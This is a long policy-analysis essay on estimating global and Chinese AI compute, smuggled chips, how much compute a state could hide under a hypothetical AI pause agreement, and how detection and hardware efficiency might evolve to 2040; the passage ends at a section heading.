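If 660,000 H100e, Epoch's median estimate of smuggled compute, is about 3 percent of the world's compute, the world had about 22 million H100e at the end of 2025. The 3 percent is rounded, so it is also consistent with the total of 20 million that ChinaTalk takes from Epoch. A 5 percent error in 22 million is 1.1 million H100e, well above the median estimate of smuggled compute. The gap of 850,000 H100e between Epoch's model and Huang's statement is also larger than that estimate. So even someone who knew exactly how much compute every declared data center held couldn't have detected the smuggled chips by subtracting that total from a public estimate of production.

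The map would have errors too. Five American companies owned 71 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but ownership data doesn't show where the chips are. Epoch also assigns a significant minority of the total to "Other" customers. Chips that haven't yet gone into service are another source of error. The five designers in the Voronoi ranking shipped about 4.5 million H100e in one quarter. If chips take a quarter to go into service, as Epoch assumes for its map, about that many are in trucks, warehouses and unfinished buildings at any time. They would all appear to be missing if inspectors compared shipments only with running chips.

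Retirement is currently the smallest term in the count. Epoch AI thinks an AI chip typically lasts three to six years, and its *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 per year since 2024. If sales had always grown at that rate, only about 6 percent of all the compute ever sold would be more than three years old. ChinaTalk could therefore ignore burned-out chips in its count with little error.

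But if sales growth slowed to 20 percent a year long before 2040, 58 percent of all the compute ever made would be more than three years old by then, and a third would be more than six years old. Anyone counting chips in 2040 might then have to establish what happened to half of the world's chips. An owner could hide working chips by reporting them as scrapped, so the count would need evidence of destruction, such as serial numbers checked by a witness at the recycling plant.

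The errors in the three terms combine. If they are independent, the error in the result is the square root of the sum of their squares:

Error in missing = √(error in produced² + error in located² + error in retired²)

Suppose, for illustration, that observers estimate 22 million H100e produced, 20 million located and 1.4 million retired, with errors of 5, 3 and 30 percent. Subtracting the located and retired compute from production leaves an estimated 0.6 million H100e missing, with an error of 1.3 million. That is consistent with no missing chips or with nearly 2 million. Reducing the error in production to 1 percent still leaves an error of almost 0.8 million, because the errors in located and retired compute are unchanged.

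Errors that all go in the same direction are worse, because more data of the same kind won't reduce them. If Epoch's assumed price is a little too high in every quarter, for example, its count is too low in every quarter. A government with the manufacturers' sales records and lists of serial numbers could avoid most of this problem by comparing lists of individual chips, as Nvidia came close to doing at Megaspeed. It would still have difficulty with chips that nobody had listed.

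### How much compute China has

ChinaTalk's supply-side estimate of China's compute, from April 2026, adds up four sources. All figures are in H100e.

| Source | Median | 90 percent range |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
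| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The low and high ends of ChinaTalk's range for the total are almost exactly the sums of the low and high ends of the other four ranges. Adding the ends this way would be right if all four estimates were too low or too high together. If their errors are independent, some will cancel, and the true 90 percent range for the total is narrower than ChinaTalk's.

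The demand-side estimate, which also came to 2.8 million, deserves less confidence than the match suggests. ChinaTalk first estimated that serving China's AI users keeps 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Chips that serve users are idle part of the time, so it divided by 55 percent to get 431,000 installed. It then added 128,000 for training, for a total of about 558,000. Finally, it divided by 20 percent, its guess at the share of all Chinese chips in use at a given moment. At 30 percent, the estimate would be 1.9 million, and at 10 percent it would be 5.6 million.

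The last step seems to count idle time twice, because the 558,000 already includes chips that are waiting for users or for the next training run. If 20 percent is the share of chips that are busy, only the busy chips should be divided by it. There are 237,000 of these serving users and about 34,000 training, averaged over the year, and dividing their sum by 20 percent gives only 1.4 million. The two methods would then differ by a factor of two. Some of that gap could be real, since the author says he may have missed whole categories of use, and military use leaves almost no public trace.

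Chinese officials publish a much higher utilization rate. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) gives 71.4 percent for the country's computing facilities but doesn't define the rate. With that rate, ChinaTalk's last step would give a total of about 780,000 H100e, which is less than its count of Chinese-made chips alone. The official rate probably measures something else, perhaps the share of racks in use.

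### The "dark compute" claim

In April 2026 the South China Morning Post reported that China might have a "dark pool" of compute thousands of times larger than its public reports suggest. The Star republished the article as *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026). The article compares a Chinese ministry's figure for the country's AI compute, 1,882 exaflops (one exaflop is 10¹⁸ FLOP per second), with China's entries in the Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers. The ratio of 6,000 implies that those entries total about 0.3 exaflops.

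The Top500 test uses 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need, while the ministry counts faster, less precise operations suited to AI. According to the article, the figures are not directly comparable, and 1,882 exaflops would be roughly 120 to 230 by the Top500 standard. That conversion alone reduces the ratio from 6,000 to between about 380 and 730.

Most of what remains comes from the choice of list. The Top500 includes only machines whose owners submit results, and Chinese institutions have stopped submitting their most advanced machines. The list doesn't estimate China's AI chips, so the headline's "current estimates" is misleading.

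ChinaTalk's count offers a fairer comparison. Tao (2025), in *China's AI compute centers*, gives China's capacity in June 2025 as 788 exaflops, measured with 16-bit numbers. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS*, report growth of 177 percent over the year to June 2026, which implies almost the same starting value, so the official series appears to use 16-bit numbers too. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ such operations per second, which makes the official 1,882 exaflops equal to about 1.9 million H100e. ChinaTalk's estimate for chips inside China, excluding the rented ones, is 1.8 million, or about 4 percent lower.

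Some of that agreement may be luck. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) gives the official total for the end of 2025 as 1,590 exaflops, twice the June figure. To reach that total, China would have had to add about 800,000 H100e in six months, but Huawei shipped 132,000 in the last three. Other Chinese makers, smuggled chips and earlier imports that went into service late could account for the increase. Officials may also have started counting more facilities. They publish too little to tell which of these explanations is right.

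China's government can probably see more compute than outsiders can, and may see much of what they miss. According to the same article, a national platform monitors 1,129 computing facilities. In September 2026 the industry ministry announced nationwide monitoring of computing power, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

### Location checks and customer records

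In 2025, CNAS proposed that chip designers add software that lets owners prove their chips are not in China. One way is for a trusted server to send the chip a random number and time how long the chip takes to return it, signed with a secret key that no other chip has. No signal travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Several servers together can narrow the chip's location to a region, but not to a building.

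This would help chip accounting by turning "chips located" into a list of devices that had recently responded. Investigators would know the serial number and first buyer of any chip that stopped responding, which is a much better lead than a gap between two estimates. But a missing response wouldn't prove smuggling, since the chip might be broken, switched off or in storage. Older chips might not support the software. CNAS also proposed that exporters notify the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, whenever a controlled chip leaves the country, moves between foreign countries or changes owner.

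Location checks don't show who is renting compute, because rented chips stay where they should be. Identifying the users requires customer records, which only the cloud companies have. ChinaTalk asked the four major American providers what share of their compute serves companies based in China, and none would say. An unsigned post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that Chinese companies could be renting between 670,000 and 9 million H100e. The upper figure is only what could be available to them, but the wide range shows that public evidence leaves the actual amount very uncertain.

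When CNAS made its proposals in June 2025, the law did not generally require location checks, though CNAS thought the Bureau could already demand them as a condition of export licenses. Washington was also asking other governments for help. Malaysia's trade minister said the United States wanted his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips (Fortune, 2025). As of April 2026, cloud companies had no general duty to report their Chinese customers. ChinaTalk wrote that imposing one would take an act of Congress or a Commerce Department decision to implement a rule the Biden administration had floated in January 2024. The November 2026 licensing rule covers shipments to foreign data centers with Chinese customers, but it doesn't by itself create a record of who uses the chips already installed.

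### When more of the chips are Chinese

Errors in estimates of Chinese production hardly affect the estimated world total today. *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Memory is Huawei's main constraint for now. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028 as Chinese memory factories expand. However, it expects Nvidia's lead in compute per gigabyte of memory to triple over the same period. Huawei hopes to close part of that gap by stacking circuits in a chip due in 2030.

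The errors matter much more for counting China's own chips. ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese-made compute ranges from 38 percent below its median to 22 percent above, even though several of the makers publish financial reports. 24 Chasa's *Китай ще увеличи изчислителните си мощности за ИИ до 10 000 екзафлопса* (2026) reports a Chinese official's forecast of nearly 10,000 exaflops by 2030, or about 10 million H100e. If Chinese factories made all of that and outsiders' estimates were no better than today's, the range would be 6 million H100e wide, more than twice ChinaTalk's estimate of all the compute China can use today.

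Nobody knows how much of the world's compute will come from Chinese factories in 2040. The larger that share, the less of the total TSMC's and Nvidia's records will cover. Cross-checking against memory production will also become less reliable if Chinese companies make the memory too. Location software in American chips won't help find Chinese ones. Plan A depends on locating nearly all chips, so its inspectors would need production records from SMIC and China's memory makers, and some way to check that no factory had omitted a production line from its records.

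## How much compute a state could hide, and what a failed search shows

Public chip counts are too imprecise to show whether a government has kept a few hundred thousand chips for itself. For its Plan A scenario, the AI Futures Project estimated that China could divert at most about 1 percent of the world's compute before an agreement without getting caught. By 2029 that could still be a million H100 equivalents or more, so the safety of the agreement would depend on how soon a search found them and what China could do with them in the meantime.

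### The estimate and its several versions

The scenario's Covert Project Supplement estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute without the US getting unambiguous evidence of it. This assumes a competent Chinese effort that begins one year before the deal, and a United States that carries out Plan A's policies competently. A reader quoted the estimate in the comments on AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a post about further research that came out the day after the scenario, and gave the median as 1.5 million H100e. One of the post's authors replied that this is "before accounting for detection", which probably means later detection, once China has the chips and starts using them.

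In the comments on the scenario, an author from the AI Futures Project said that the branch about a Chinese covert project assumes about 500,000 H100e, and that the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. Astral Codex Ten says the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The table puts all of these figures on the same scale, using 200 million H100e as the world total.

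| Figure | Share of world compute | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Low end of the supplement's interval | 0.1% | 200,000 |
| Covert project in the scenario | 0.25% | 500,000 |
| Median | 0.75% | 1.5 million |
| High end of the supplement's interval | 1.4% | 2.8 million |
| Remainder if 98.5 percent is located | 1.5% | 3 million |

After rounding, the 98.5 percent figure matches the pessimistic end of the interval, so it is not a best guess. It makes more sense as a minimum for what the inspectors would find.

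The median is harder to place because the 200 million figure is for the start of 2029 and the deal comes later. If the estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low by a given factor, the median share should be the geometric mean of 0.1 and 1.4 percent, which is 0.37 percent. That equals 1.5 million H100e if the world has 400 million. If compute grows 2.5-fold per year, it would go from 200 to 400 million in about nine months, so the figures fit a deal that starts in the autumn of 2029. This is only a reconstruction, but if it is right, the scenario's 500,000 H100e is close to the bottom of the interval. The branch meant to show what happens when China cheats would then show China hiding much less compute than the authors expect.

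Astral Codex Ten confidently infers from locating 98.5 percent of the world's existing chips that at least 98.5 percent of China's are under inspection. This doesn't follow, because the missing chips could be mostly in China. At the end of 2025, China had a little under a tenth of the world's compute. If its share is a tenth in 2029, it will have 20 million of the world's 200 million H100e, and the median estimate of 1.5 million hidden H100e would be 7.5 percent of China's total. At the high end of the interval, China would be hiding 14 percent.

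The estimate covers only one of the two parties. American companies own most of the world's compute, so the US government could set aside 1.5 million H100e by diverting about 1 percent of what the five largest owners have. China would need some assurance about that before signing.

### What the estimate takes for granted

The most important assumption is competent enforcement. Plan A assumes that America makes good choices while everyone else follows their incentives. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that a scenario can't stress-test a policy if it assumes the political transformation the policy needs. This criticism is fair, particularly of the interval, which depends on that assumption. If export officials are short of staff or a president loses interest, 1.4 percent is no longer a valid bound.

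The authors don't claim that such competence is likely. Friedman reports that they individually give Plan A a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and that their analysis puts the chance of the agreement collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years at about 48 percent. Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) notes on an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, the project's leader, give 5 to 20 percent for Plan A "or something like it".

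The estimate also assumes that China starts preparing only a year before a deal. A government that saw a deal coming sooner could start sooner, and any chips it had already smuggled in would be available from the first day. The US could also act before a deal to limit what China can hide. Kokotajlo wants it to adopt chip tracking and whistleblower protections, and to either enforce export controls properly or repeal them.

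The investigators would also need far better records than the public has, since a 1 percent error in a count of 200 million H100e is 2 million H100e, more than the median estimate of what China could hide. Astral Codex Ten describes tracing chips through the customer records of Nvidia and TSMC, which could work for chips with a known first buyer but would help less with chips that China makes itself.

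Finally, the interval allows for diversions that the US suspects but can't prove. Algorism, a group that promotes standards of conduct for people and AIs, points out in an essay that someone has to decide whether an anomaly in the records is a mistake or part of a covert project. The group drafted the essay with AI systems, and it contains no new evidence, but the point is sound. An agency could find many anomalies and still have no unambiguous evidence.

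The AI Futures Project acknowledges substantial uncertainty about the numbers and says in its post that many on the team had different intuitions about covert projects.

### The power that a covert project would need

The power a hidden cluster would draw depends mainly on its chips. The next table applies the efficiencies of known and planned sites to the scenario's covert project and to the median estimate. It covers only IT power, so cooling and other overhead would add to these figures.

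| Type of chip | H100e per MW | Power for 500,000 H100e | Power for 1.5 million H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huawei Ascend, as in Inner Mongolia | 500 | 1,000 MW | 3,000 MW |
| Nvidia H100 | 770 | 650 MW | 1,950 MW |
| Mix at Colossus 2 | 1,180 | 420 MW | 1,270 MW |
| Mix projected for Google Omaha, mid-2028 | 2,290 | 220 MW | 660 MW |

China can make chips without leaving a foreign sales record, but those chips need the most power. The most efficient chips are American, and an American company has a record of selling them to someone.

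Even the smaller figures are large for a single customer, but heavy industry has many customers that size. Making a ton of aluminum takes roughly 14 megawatt-hours of electricity, so a smelter that produces 500,000 tons a year draws about 800 MW day and night. China makes more than 40 million tons a year, so its smelters alone draw over 60 GW. The whole country uses about 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, an average of more than 1,100 GW, and 650 MW is about 0.06 percent of that.

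National electricity statistics are therefore useless for finding a covert project of this size, since ordinary revisions to them could be larger than the project's consumption. Local data are much more useful, because a few hundred megawatts is a large share of what a single substation or power line carries. An analyst who knows what every large customer in a district makes can check whether each customer's output matches its electricity use. China's grid companies could do this easily. A foreign government would need to get their data through the agreement or through spies.

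A project that generated its power on site with ship reactors would still be large. Russia's floating power station, the Akademik Lomonosov, has two reactors of a type developed for icebreakers and supplies about 70 MW. A project that needed 220 MW would take three such stations, and one that needed 650 MW would take nine. These reactors also release two or three times as much energy in waste heat as they deliver in electricity, so generating power on site would add to the heat a search could detect.

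Satellite images would very likely include the site, since satellites photograph the whole of China repeatedly. But without a tip, a government agency would have to pick it out from a great many other industrial sites with large electrical and cooling equipment.

The tip would most likely come from a person. A site of several hundred megawatts needs builders, electricians, technicians and researchers, and over the years some of them will leave, quarrel with a superior or change their minds. One reader of the scenario puts the chance that espionage would uncover a covert project at over 70 percent, but that estimate assumes a world that has also dismantled its chip factories, where any sign of advanced AI would stand out more than in Plan A. The AI Futures Project's author says it "seems very likely" that the US would detect a project of 500,000 H100e, but is more confident about what later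 technology could achieve.

### Five years without a find

Suppose that investigators search for five years and find nothing. How much that should reassure them depends on how likely they were to find a project if there was one. Bayes' rule gives the size of the effect:

Chance of a project after n years without a find = p(1 − d)ⁿ ÷ [p(1 − d)ⁿ + (1 − p)]

Here p is the chance, before the search begins, that a covert project exists, and d is the chance of finding an existing project in any one year. The formula assumes that investigators never mistake an innocent site for a covert one.

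If p is 20 percent, a figure chosen purely for illustration, then 200 of 1,000 situations like this one contain a project. If the search has a 30 percent chance of success each year, about 34 of the 200 projects remain undetected after five years. The search also finds nothing in the 800 situations without a project, so it fails in 834 situations altogether, and 34 out of 834 is 4 percent. With a 10 percent chance of success each year, 118 projects remain undetected, and 118 out of 918 is 13 percent. Five years of failed searching therefore lowers the probability of a project from 20 percent to 4 percent in the first case, but only to 13 percent in the second.

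Nobody has measured d for covert AI projects. If the reader's 70 percent is the chance of detection over a ten-year search, then d is about 11 percent a year, close to the less reassuring of the two examples.

The calculation also treats each year as an independent chance to find a site, which is its weakest point. An agency that missed a site because it misread the building in the first year will probably misread it again in the second. If it has no source in the right ministry, it may not have one next year either. Because failures in different years share causes, five of them are weaker evidence than five independent failures would be.

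Suppose a project is equally likely to be careless or careful. Each year, the search has a 58 percent chance of finding a careless project and a 2 percent chance of finding a careful one. The average chance in the first year is still 30 percent.

| Yearly chance of finding a project | Chance of a project after 5 years without a find | After 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 percent, independent each year | 4% | 0.7% |
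| 10 percent, independent each year | 13% | 8% |
| 58 or 2 percent, depending on the project | 10% | 9% |

In the third row, five years of searching without finding anything nearly rules out a careless project, and the next five years add almost no evidence. Investigators who kept repeating the same search would wrongly believe their evidence was still accumulating. They would learn more from a new kind of search that could also find careful projects, such as one that used a defector's account or previously closed records.

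A reader of the scenario quotes one of the plan's targets as 99.99 percent confidence that 99.9 percent of the compute was verified. The remaining 0.1 percent would be 200,000 H100e. If the target also covers undeclared chips, waiting would take too long to meet it. Starting from a 20 percent chance that a hidden project exists, it would take 22 years of failed searches to bring that chance down to 0.01 percent, if each year's search had an independent 30 percent chance of finding the project. With a 10 percent chance each year, it would take 74 years.

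The AI Futures Project expects better tools to supply the missing confidence. In its scenario, the parties are very confident by 2040 that no covert project exists, because they have lie detectors and a way for AIs to audit private records without revealing them. Asking an official about undeclared clusters under a reliable lie detector would be a new kind of search in the sense just described, but the technology doesn't exist yet. The project estimates that such lie detectors are about two-thirds likely in a world that pauses AI at the level of top human experts.

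A good search also deters cheating. A government that faces a 30 percent yearly risk of exposure has a 97 percent chance of being caught within ten years, and may decide not to start. At 10 percent a year, the risk over the decade is still 65 percent. Better detection therefore lowers the 20 percent as well as exposing a hidden project sooner. The scenario's readers disagree about how much it lowers it. One expects that governments frightened enough of AI to sign such a deal wouldn't want to cheat. Another replies that each side would still gain power from slightly better AI than the treaty allows, however dangerous both think AI is.

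### The reactor at Al Kibar

Nuclear history gives reason for caution about high estimates of d. In 2001 Syria began building a reactor near Al Kibar, in the east of the country, with North Korean help. Syria belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections at its declared sites, but it never declared this one. Israel bombed the reactor in September 2007, and in April 2008 US intelligence officials explained publicly how they had identified it. They had seen the building in earlier satellite images, but they couldn't tell what it was for until they obtained photographs taken inside it in 2007.

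So it took about six years from the start of construction to a confident identification. If d were 30 percent, a project would have only a 12 percent chance of lasting that long. At 10 percent the chance would be 53 percent. The case therefore fits the lower figure better, but a single case can't establish a rate, and this one is well known partly because the discovery came so late. (The opposite bias exists too, because nobody can list the projects that were never found.)

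The comparison is also imperfect. Under Plan A, a great power would conduct a dedicated search of China, but no agreement had set up such a search of Syria before 2007. The reactor also gave off no heat because it hadn't started operating, whereas a covert data center has to run, and so give off heat, to be useful to its owner. Both differences suggest that investigators would find a data center sooner. But they could still have pictures of the building without recognizing what it was, as happened in Syria, where the analysts lacked someone who had been inside.

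### Whether a small project would get anywhere

The AI Futures Project is optimistic mainly because a covert project with few chips would progress slowly, even if investigators didn't find every hidden chip. Researchers need compute to test new methods as well as to train the final model. In the scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e goes to AI research and development, so the covert project's 500,000 is about one two-hundredth of what the rest of the world uses for the same purpose.

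As a rule of thumb, the project estimates that an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly design better AIs, takes six times as long with a tenth of the compute (80 percent interval 3.5 to 8 times). Another reader calculated that the scenario pauses AI about a year before superintelligence would otherwise arrive, and asked why the covert project should then need more than ten years to do one year's work. The slowdown from having less compute explains most of the difference.

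How slow the project would be depends heavily on which amounts of compute are compared. If the rule holds for every further factor of ten, which is an extrapolation, one two-hundredth of the compute makes progress 62 times slower, with a range from 18 to 120. But the pause interrupted the work of individual companies. If the leading one had a quarter of the world's research compute, or 25 million H100e, and China had hidden the median amount of 1.5 million instead of the scenario's 500,000, the covert project would be only nine times slower, with a range from five to thirteen. Astral Codex Ten's summary, that a covert project would take "somewhere north of a decade" to give China a decisive advantage, would then no longer be reliable.

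These figures also leave out what the covert project would learn from other people's research. Plan A requires AI companies to publish their research, so a covert team could read about nearly every new method without running the experiments behind it. Its authors accept this, and one of them puts it as "Algorithms diffuse to covert projects, but compute doesn't". The scenario therefore lets legal AI improve mainly by adding chips while regulators hold back research into better methods, because a team with a fixed number of chips gains little from a method that needs ten times as many.

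That defense depends on regulators being able to tell the two kinds of progress apart. If a lawful laboratory publishes a method that works well on modest hardware, the covert project can use it at once. One reader thinks researchers will probably find such a method. Another considers it unlikely because he thinks about 90 percent of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of compute. The authors list this question among those that need more work, along with how to encourage methods that help only at large scale. One of them has conceded that most of the slowing has to come from regulation, not openness. The competent regulators who limited the number of hidden chips would therefore also have to control research on algorithms, which is harder because ideas aren't physical objects with serial numbers.

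Stealing a model would be another shortcut. Someone who copies a leading model's weights gets the result of its training without needing the compute. Someone who trains another model on the leading model's answers, which is called distillation, gets part of that result. The scenario assumes that the companies soon learn to prevent the theft, and its authors ask for better ways to limit what distillation can transfer.

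The argument from slowness also depends on the legal projects staying ahead of the hidden one, so that their AIs could help defend everyone else. One author points out that the hidden project would be more dangerous under a complete halt. With, say, 100,000 hidden chips, it might make its methods ten or a hundred times more efficient while everyone else stood still, and end up ahead.

A covert project that lags behind the legal ones could still build a dangerous system. The one in this scenario has 500,000 H100e, 25 times the roughly 20,000 chips that Heim estimated for the leading systems of January 2025. It could easily build a model of that generation, and much better ones as methods improved. That much hidden compute may well be tolerable for years if the worry is that China might secretly reach superintelligence first. But the size of the legal projects doesn't affect the risk that someone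 might secretly train a model able to help design a biological weapon.

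## Growth in total compute and the falling compute needed for a given capability, to 2040

Companies are building more and larger AI data centers every year, which makes the leading sites easier to see. Meanwhile, chips do more work per watt and developers learn to train models with less computation, so any given capability, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon, needs less and less hardware.

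### Projections to 2031

Most published projections stop around 2030. The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* covers all data centers, with or without AI chips. The AI Futures Project's 2025 forecast and its newer one count only AI compute. Europe 2031, a scenario about Europe's place in AI, extends the newer forecast by a year with a curve that levels off. Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, studied the demands of the largest single training runs.

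| Projection | Reaches | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| IEA | 2030 | 950 TWh a year for all data centers, up from 485 in 2025 |
| AI Futures Project, April 2025 | End of 2027 | 100 million H100e on 62 GW |
| AI Futures Project, newer forecast | 2030 | 300 GW of AI compute |
| Europe 2031 | 2031 | About 370 GW of AI compute, up from 30 in early 2026 |
| Epoch AI and EPRI | 2030 | 4 to 16 GW for the largest training runs |

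The figures for 2030 differ widely. If 300 GW of AI capacity runs at 60 to 80 percent on average, it uses about 1,600 to 2,100 TWh a year, around twice what the IEA expects all data centers to use that year.

The IEA expects the electricity use of AI-focused data centers to grow about half as fast through 2030 as it did in 2025. It rose 50 percent that year, according to Enlit, an energy trade publication that covered the agency's findings. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* projects that it will triple by 2030, an average of about 25 percent a year. The agency attributes the slowdown to bottlenecks, some of which take years to clear. Its *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) lists gas turbines, transformers, grid connections, new transmission lines, memory and chip packaging.

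Europe 2031 also assumes a slowdown, but a later one, with growth falling from 2.2 times a year now to 1.25 times by 2031. It expects the main limit to be EUV lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. It forecasts about 700 of them by 2031, and if half their capacity went to AI, they could produce chips for 390 to 430 GW. Chip factories could therefore supply enough chips for 370 GW, but this is little evidence that so many chips could be connected to a power supply. Developers' plans are closer to the faster forecasts. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI had 1.9 GW in 2025 and internally forecasts a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW, OpenAI alone would account for 11 to 15 percent of the increase that the IEA expects from the whole industry by 2030.

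Investors may slow growth too. Epoch AI argues that they will fund perhaps a tenfold expansion and wait to see what it earns, rather than pay for a thousandfold expansion at once, and that each step takes longer to build than the last. A developer can rent a few thousand chips within days and buy tens of thousands in about half a year, but a very large data center takes one to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Epoch's best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time, which would delay the first trillion-dollar cluster from about 2030 to about 2035. Epoch allows that the effect could be smaller, since xAI built its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Long lead times help outside observers because a site is visibly under construction for years before it can be used for training.

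### Stretching the projections to 2040

Any figure for 2040 depends on what its author assumes about money, power and chips. *Supply Capacity Model*, an automated analysis with no named author, estimates 959 million H100e. It assumes that annual spending rises to about $3 trillion, and that money limits growth until 2036 and chip supply afterwards. The estimate falls to 349 million if chips are scarcer and rises to 1.68 billion if money is plentiful. The model deserves little weight as a forecast. At the 550 watts per H100e that the AI Futures Project expected for 2027, Europe 2031's 370 GW would amount to about 670 million H100e nine years before 2040.

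Europe 2031's curve would be hard to sustain through 2040. If AI capacity kept growing 25 percent a year after 2031, it would reach about 2,760 GW in 2040. At 60 to 80 percent load, it would use roughly half as much electricity as the IEA's figures imply for the whole world in 2030. The AI Futures Project estimated $15,000 per H100e for 2027, which works out to $27 billion per GW. At that price, the capacity added in 2040 alone would cost about $15 trillion, more than twenty times what America's biggest technology companies are spending on computing clusters this year. AI may make the world rich enough to afford this, but extending the curve requires assuming that it will. With growth of 10 percent a year, capacity would reach about 870 GW in 2040.

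Even if growth stopped in 2031, the world would have about twelve times the AI power capacity it had at the start of 2026. A training run of 4 to 16 GW would need three to thirteen times as much power as the largest site Epoch knows of today. If the developer ran it at a single site, that site would be obvious in satellite images.

### If investment collapses

Growth could also end in a crash. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that current trends can continue until 2030, but it lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not. The IEA warns that some planned data centers may never be completed, as Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* reports.

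Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) includes a conservative case that is the closest thing to a crash in the published forecasts. In this case, companies finish the clusters they have already started, but disappointing progress keeps them from building much larger ones. Investment in the largest cluster levels off at $30 billion by 2030, compared with $200 billion in the median case. Even so, the number of notable models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP reaches 61 by 2030, compared with 235 in the median case. A capability would therefore still spread after the leading companies had reached it, even if they stopped building much larger clusters.

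Epoch doesn't say what would happen to the buildings and chips. The buildings would stay on the map, but observers could learn less from it. An idle site would look cold from above whether or not it still held its chips, and a site converted to bitcoin mining or ordinary cloud services would still give off heat.

Sales are the bigger worry. If a company with a million H100e failed and its creditors sold them in lots of 760, the size at which the US licensing rule of November 2026 takes effect, there would be about 1,300 lots, each drawing about 1 MW. Something similar happened in September 2022, when the cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped rewarding people for computing with graphics cards and many of them sold their cards secondhand. AI chips would be somewhat harder to disperse, because Nvidia sells many of its newest ones in liquid-cooled racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts each, and few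 small buyers have anywhere to put one.

The danger would also fade with time. Most of the chips sold in a 2029 crash would have stopped working by 2035, unless the buyers kept them in storage. Inspectors would have the most trouble in the years just after the crash, when falling prices would let people buy large amounts of compute they could never have afforded new, and bankrupt owners would have little reason to keep good records.

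### From 130 MW to less than 10

To see how fast a fixed capability can drop out of sight, take 100,000 H100s, which draw about 130 MW with their servers. The power needed to get the same result in the same time t years later is:

Power = 130 MW ÷ (yearly hardware gain × yearly algorithmic gain)ᵗ

If performance per watt improves by a factor of 1.6 each year and methods stay the same, the site needs less than 10 MW after about 5.5 years. After 14 years, in 2040, it needs about 0.18 MW, no more than a supermarket might use. If better methods also cut the required computation to a third each year, the site falls below 10 MW in about 1.6 years. The other rows of the table use rates from the evidence discussed below.

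| Hardware gain per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Below 10 MW after | Power after 14 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.24 | None | 11.9 years | 6.4 MW |
| 1.24 | 1.3 | 5.4 years | 0.16 MW |
| 1.6 | None | 5.5 years | 0.18 MW |
| 1.6 | 2.1 | 2.1 years | 5.6 watts |
| 1.6 | 3 | 1.6 years | 0.04 watts |

The last two results aren't credible. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and it would be astonishing if 0.04 watts were enough in 2040 for work that takes 100,000 H100s today. The fast rates will have to slow at some point, but they need to last only about two years to bring the site below 10 MW, so the dates in the third column are much more believable than the power figures in the fourth.

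### How far chips can improve

A hardware gain of 1.6 times a year is plausible for new chips. Epoch's estimates of compute per megawatt at Google's Omaha site rise by almost exactly that much a year between the first and third buildings, though the estimates depend on inferred chip types.

The AI Futures Project's forecast implies a slower rate, with power per H100e falling from 1.3 kilowatts in 2023 to 0.55 kilowatts in 2027, or by a factor of 1.24 a year. Even that may have been optimistic for the world's chips as a whole. The forecast for 2025 was 0.75 kilowatts, but dividing Europe 2031's 30 GW by the roughly 22 million H100e in existence at the time gives about 1.4 kilowatts. The two sources may define power differently, however.

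The power a hidden site needs depends on the best chips its owner can get. With chips like those in Google's newest building, 100,000 H100e would already need only about 71 MW. A Chinese project limited to Huawei's Ascend chips would need about 200 MW, so it would take several years longer to fit the same compute into a site of any given size.

Physics limits how energy-efficient computing can become, but current hardware is far from that limit. At room temperature, erasing one bit of information takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. An H100 with its share of the server uses about 1.3 × 10⁻¹² joules per FLOP, over 400 million times as much. One FLOP involves thousands of bit operations, so the real margin is smaller, but it still far exceeds the 720-fold gain from improving efficiency 1.6 times a year for 14 years.

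Practical limits will come much sooner. Wires inside a chip lose energy, and transistors need signals well above the background noise to work reliably. Some past gains came from shortening numbers from 16 bits to 8 and then 4, and there isn't much left to cut. The AI Futures Project itself describes improvements in chip efficiency as getting harder to achieve.

However, an early limit on chip efficiency wouldn't make much difference to visibility. Suppose, for illustration, that chips can never be more than 200 times as efficient as the H100. If efficiency improves by a factor of 1.6 a year, chips would reach that limit in about 11 years, and the site would then stay at 0.65 MW instead of falling to 0.18 MW. Even if the limit were only 20 times the H100's efficiency, the site would end up at 6.5 MW.

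### How fast algorithms improve

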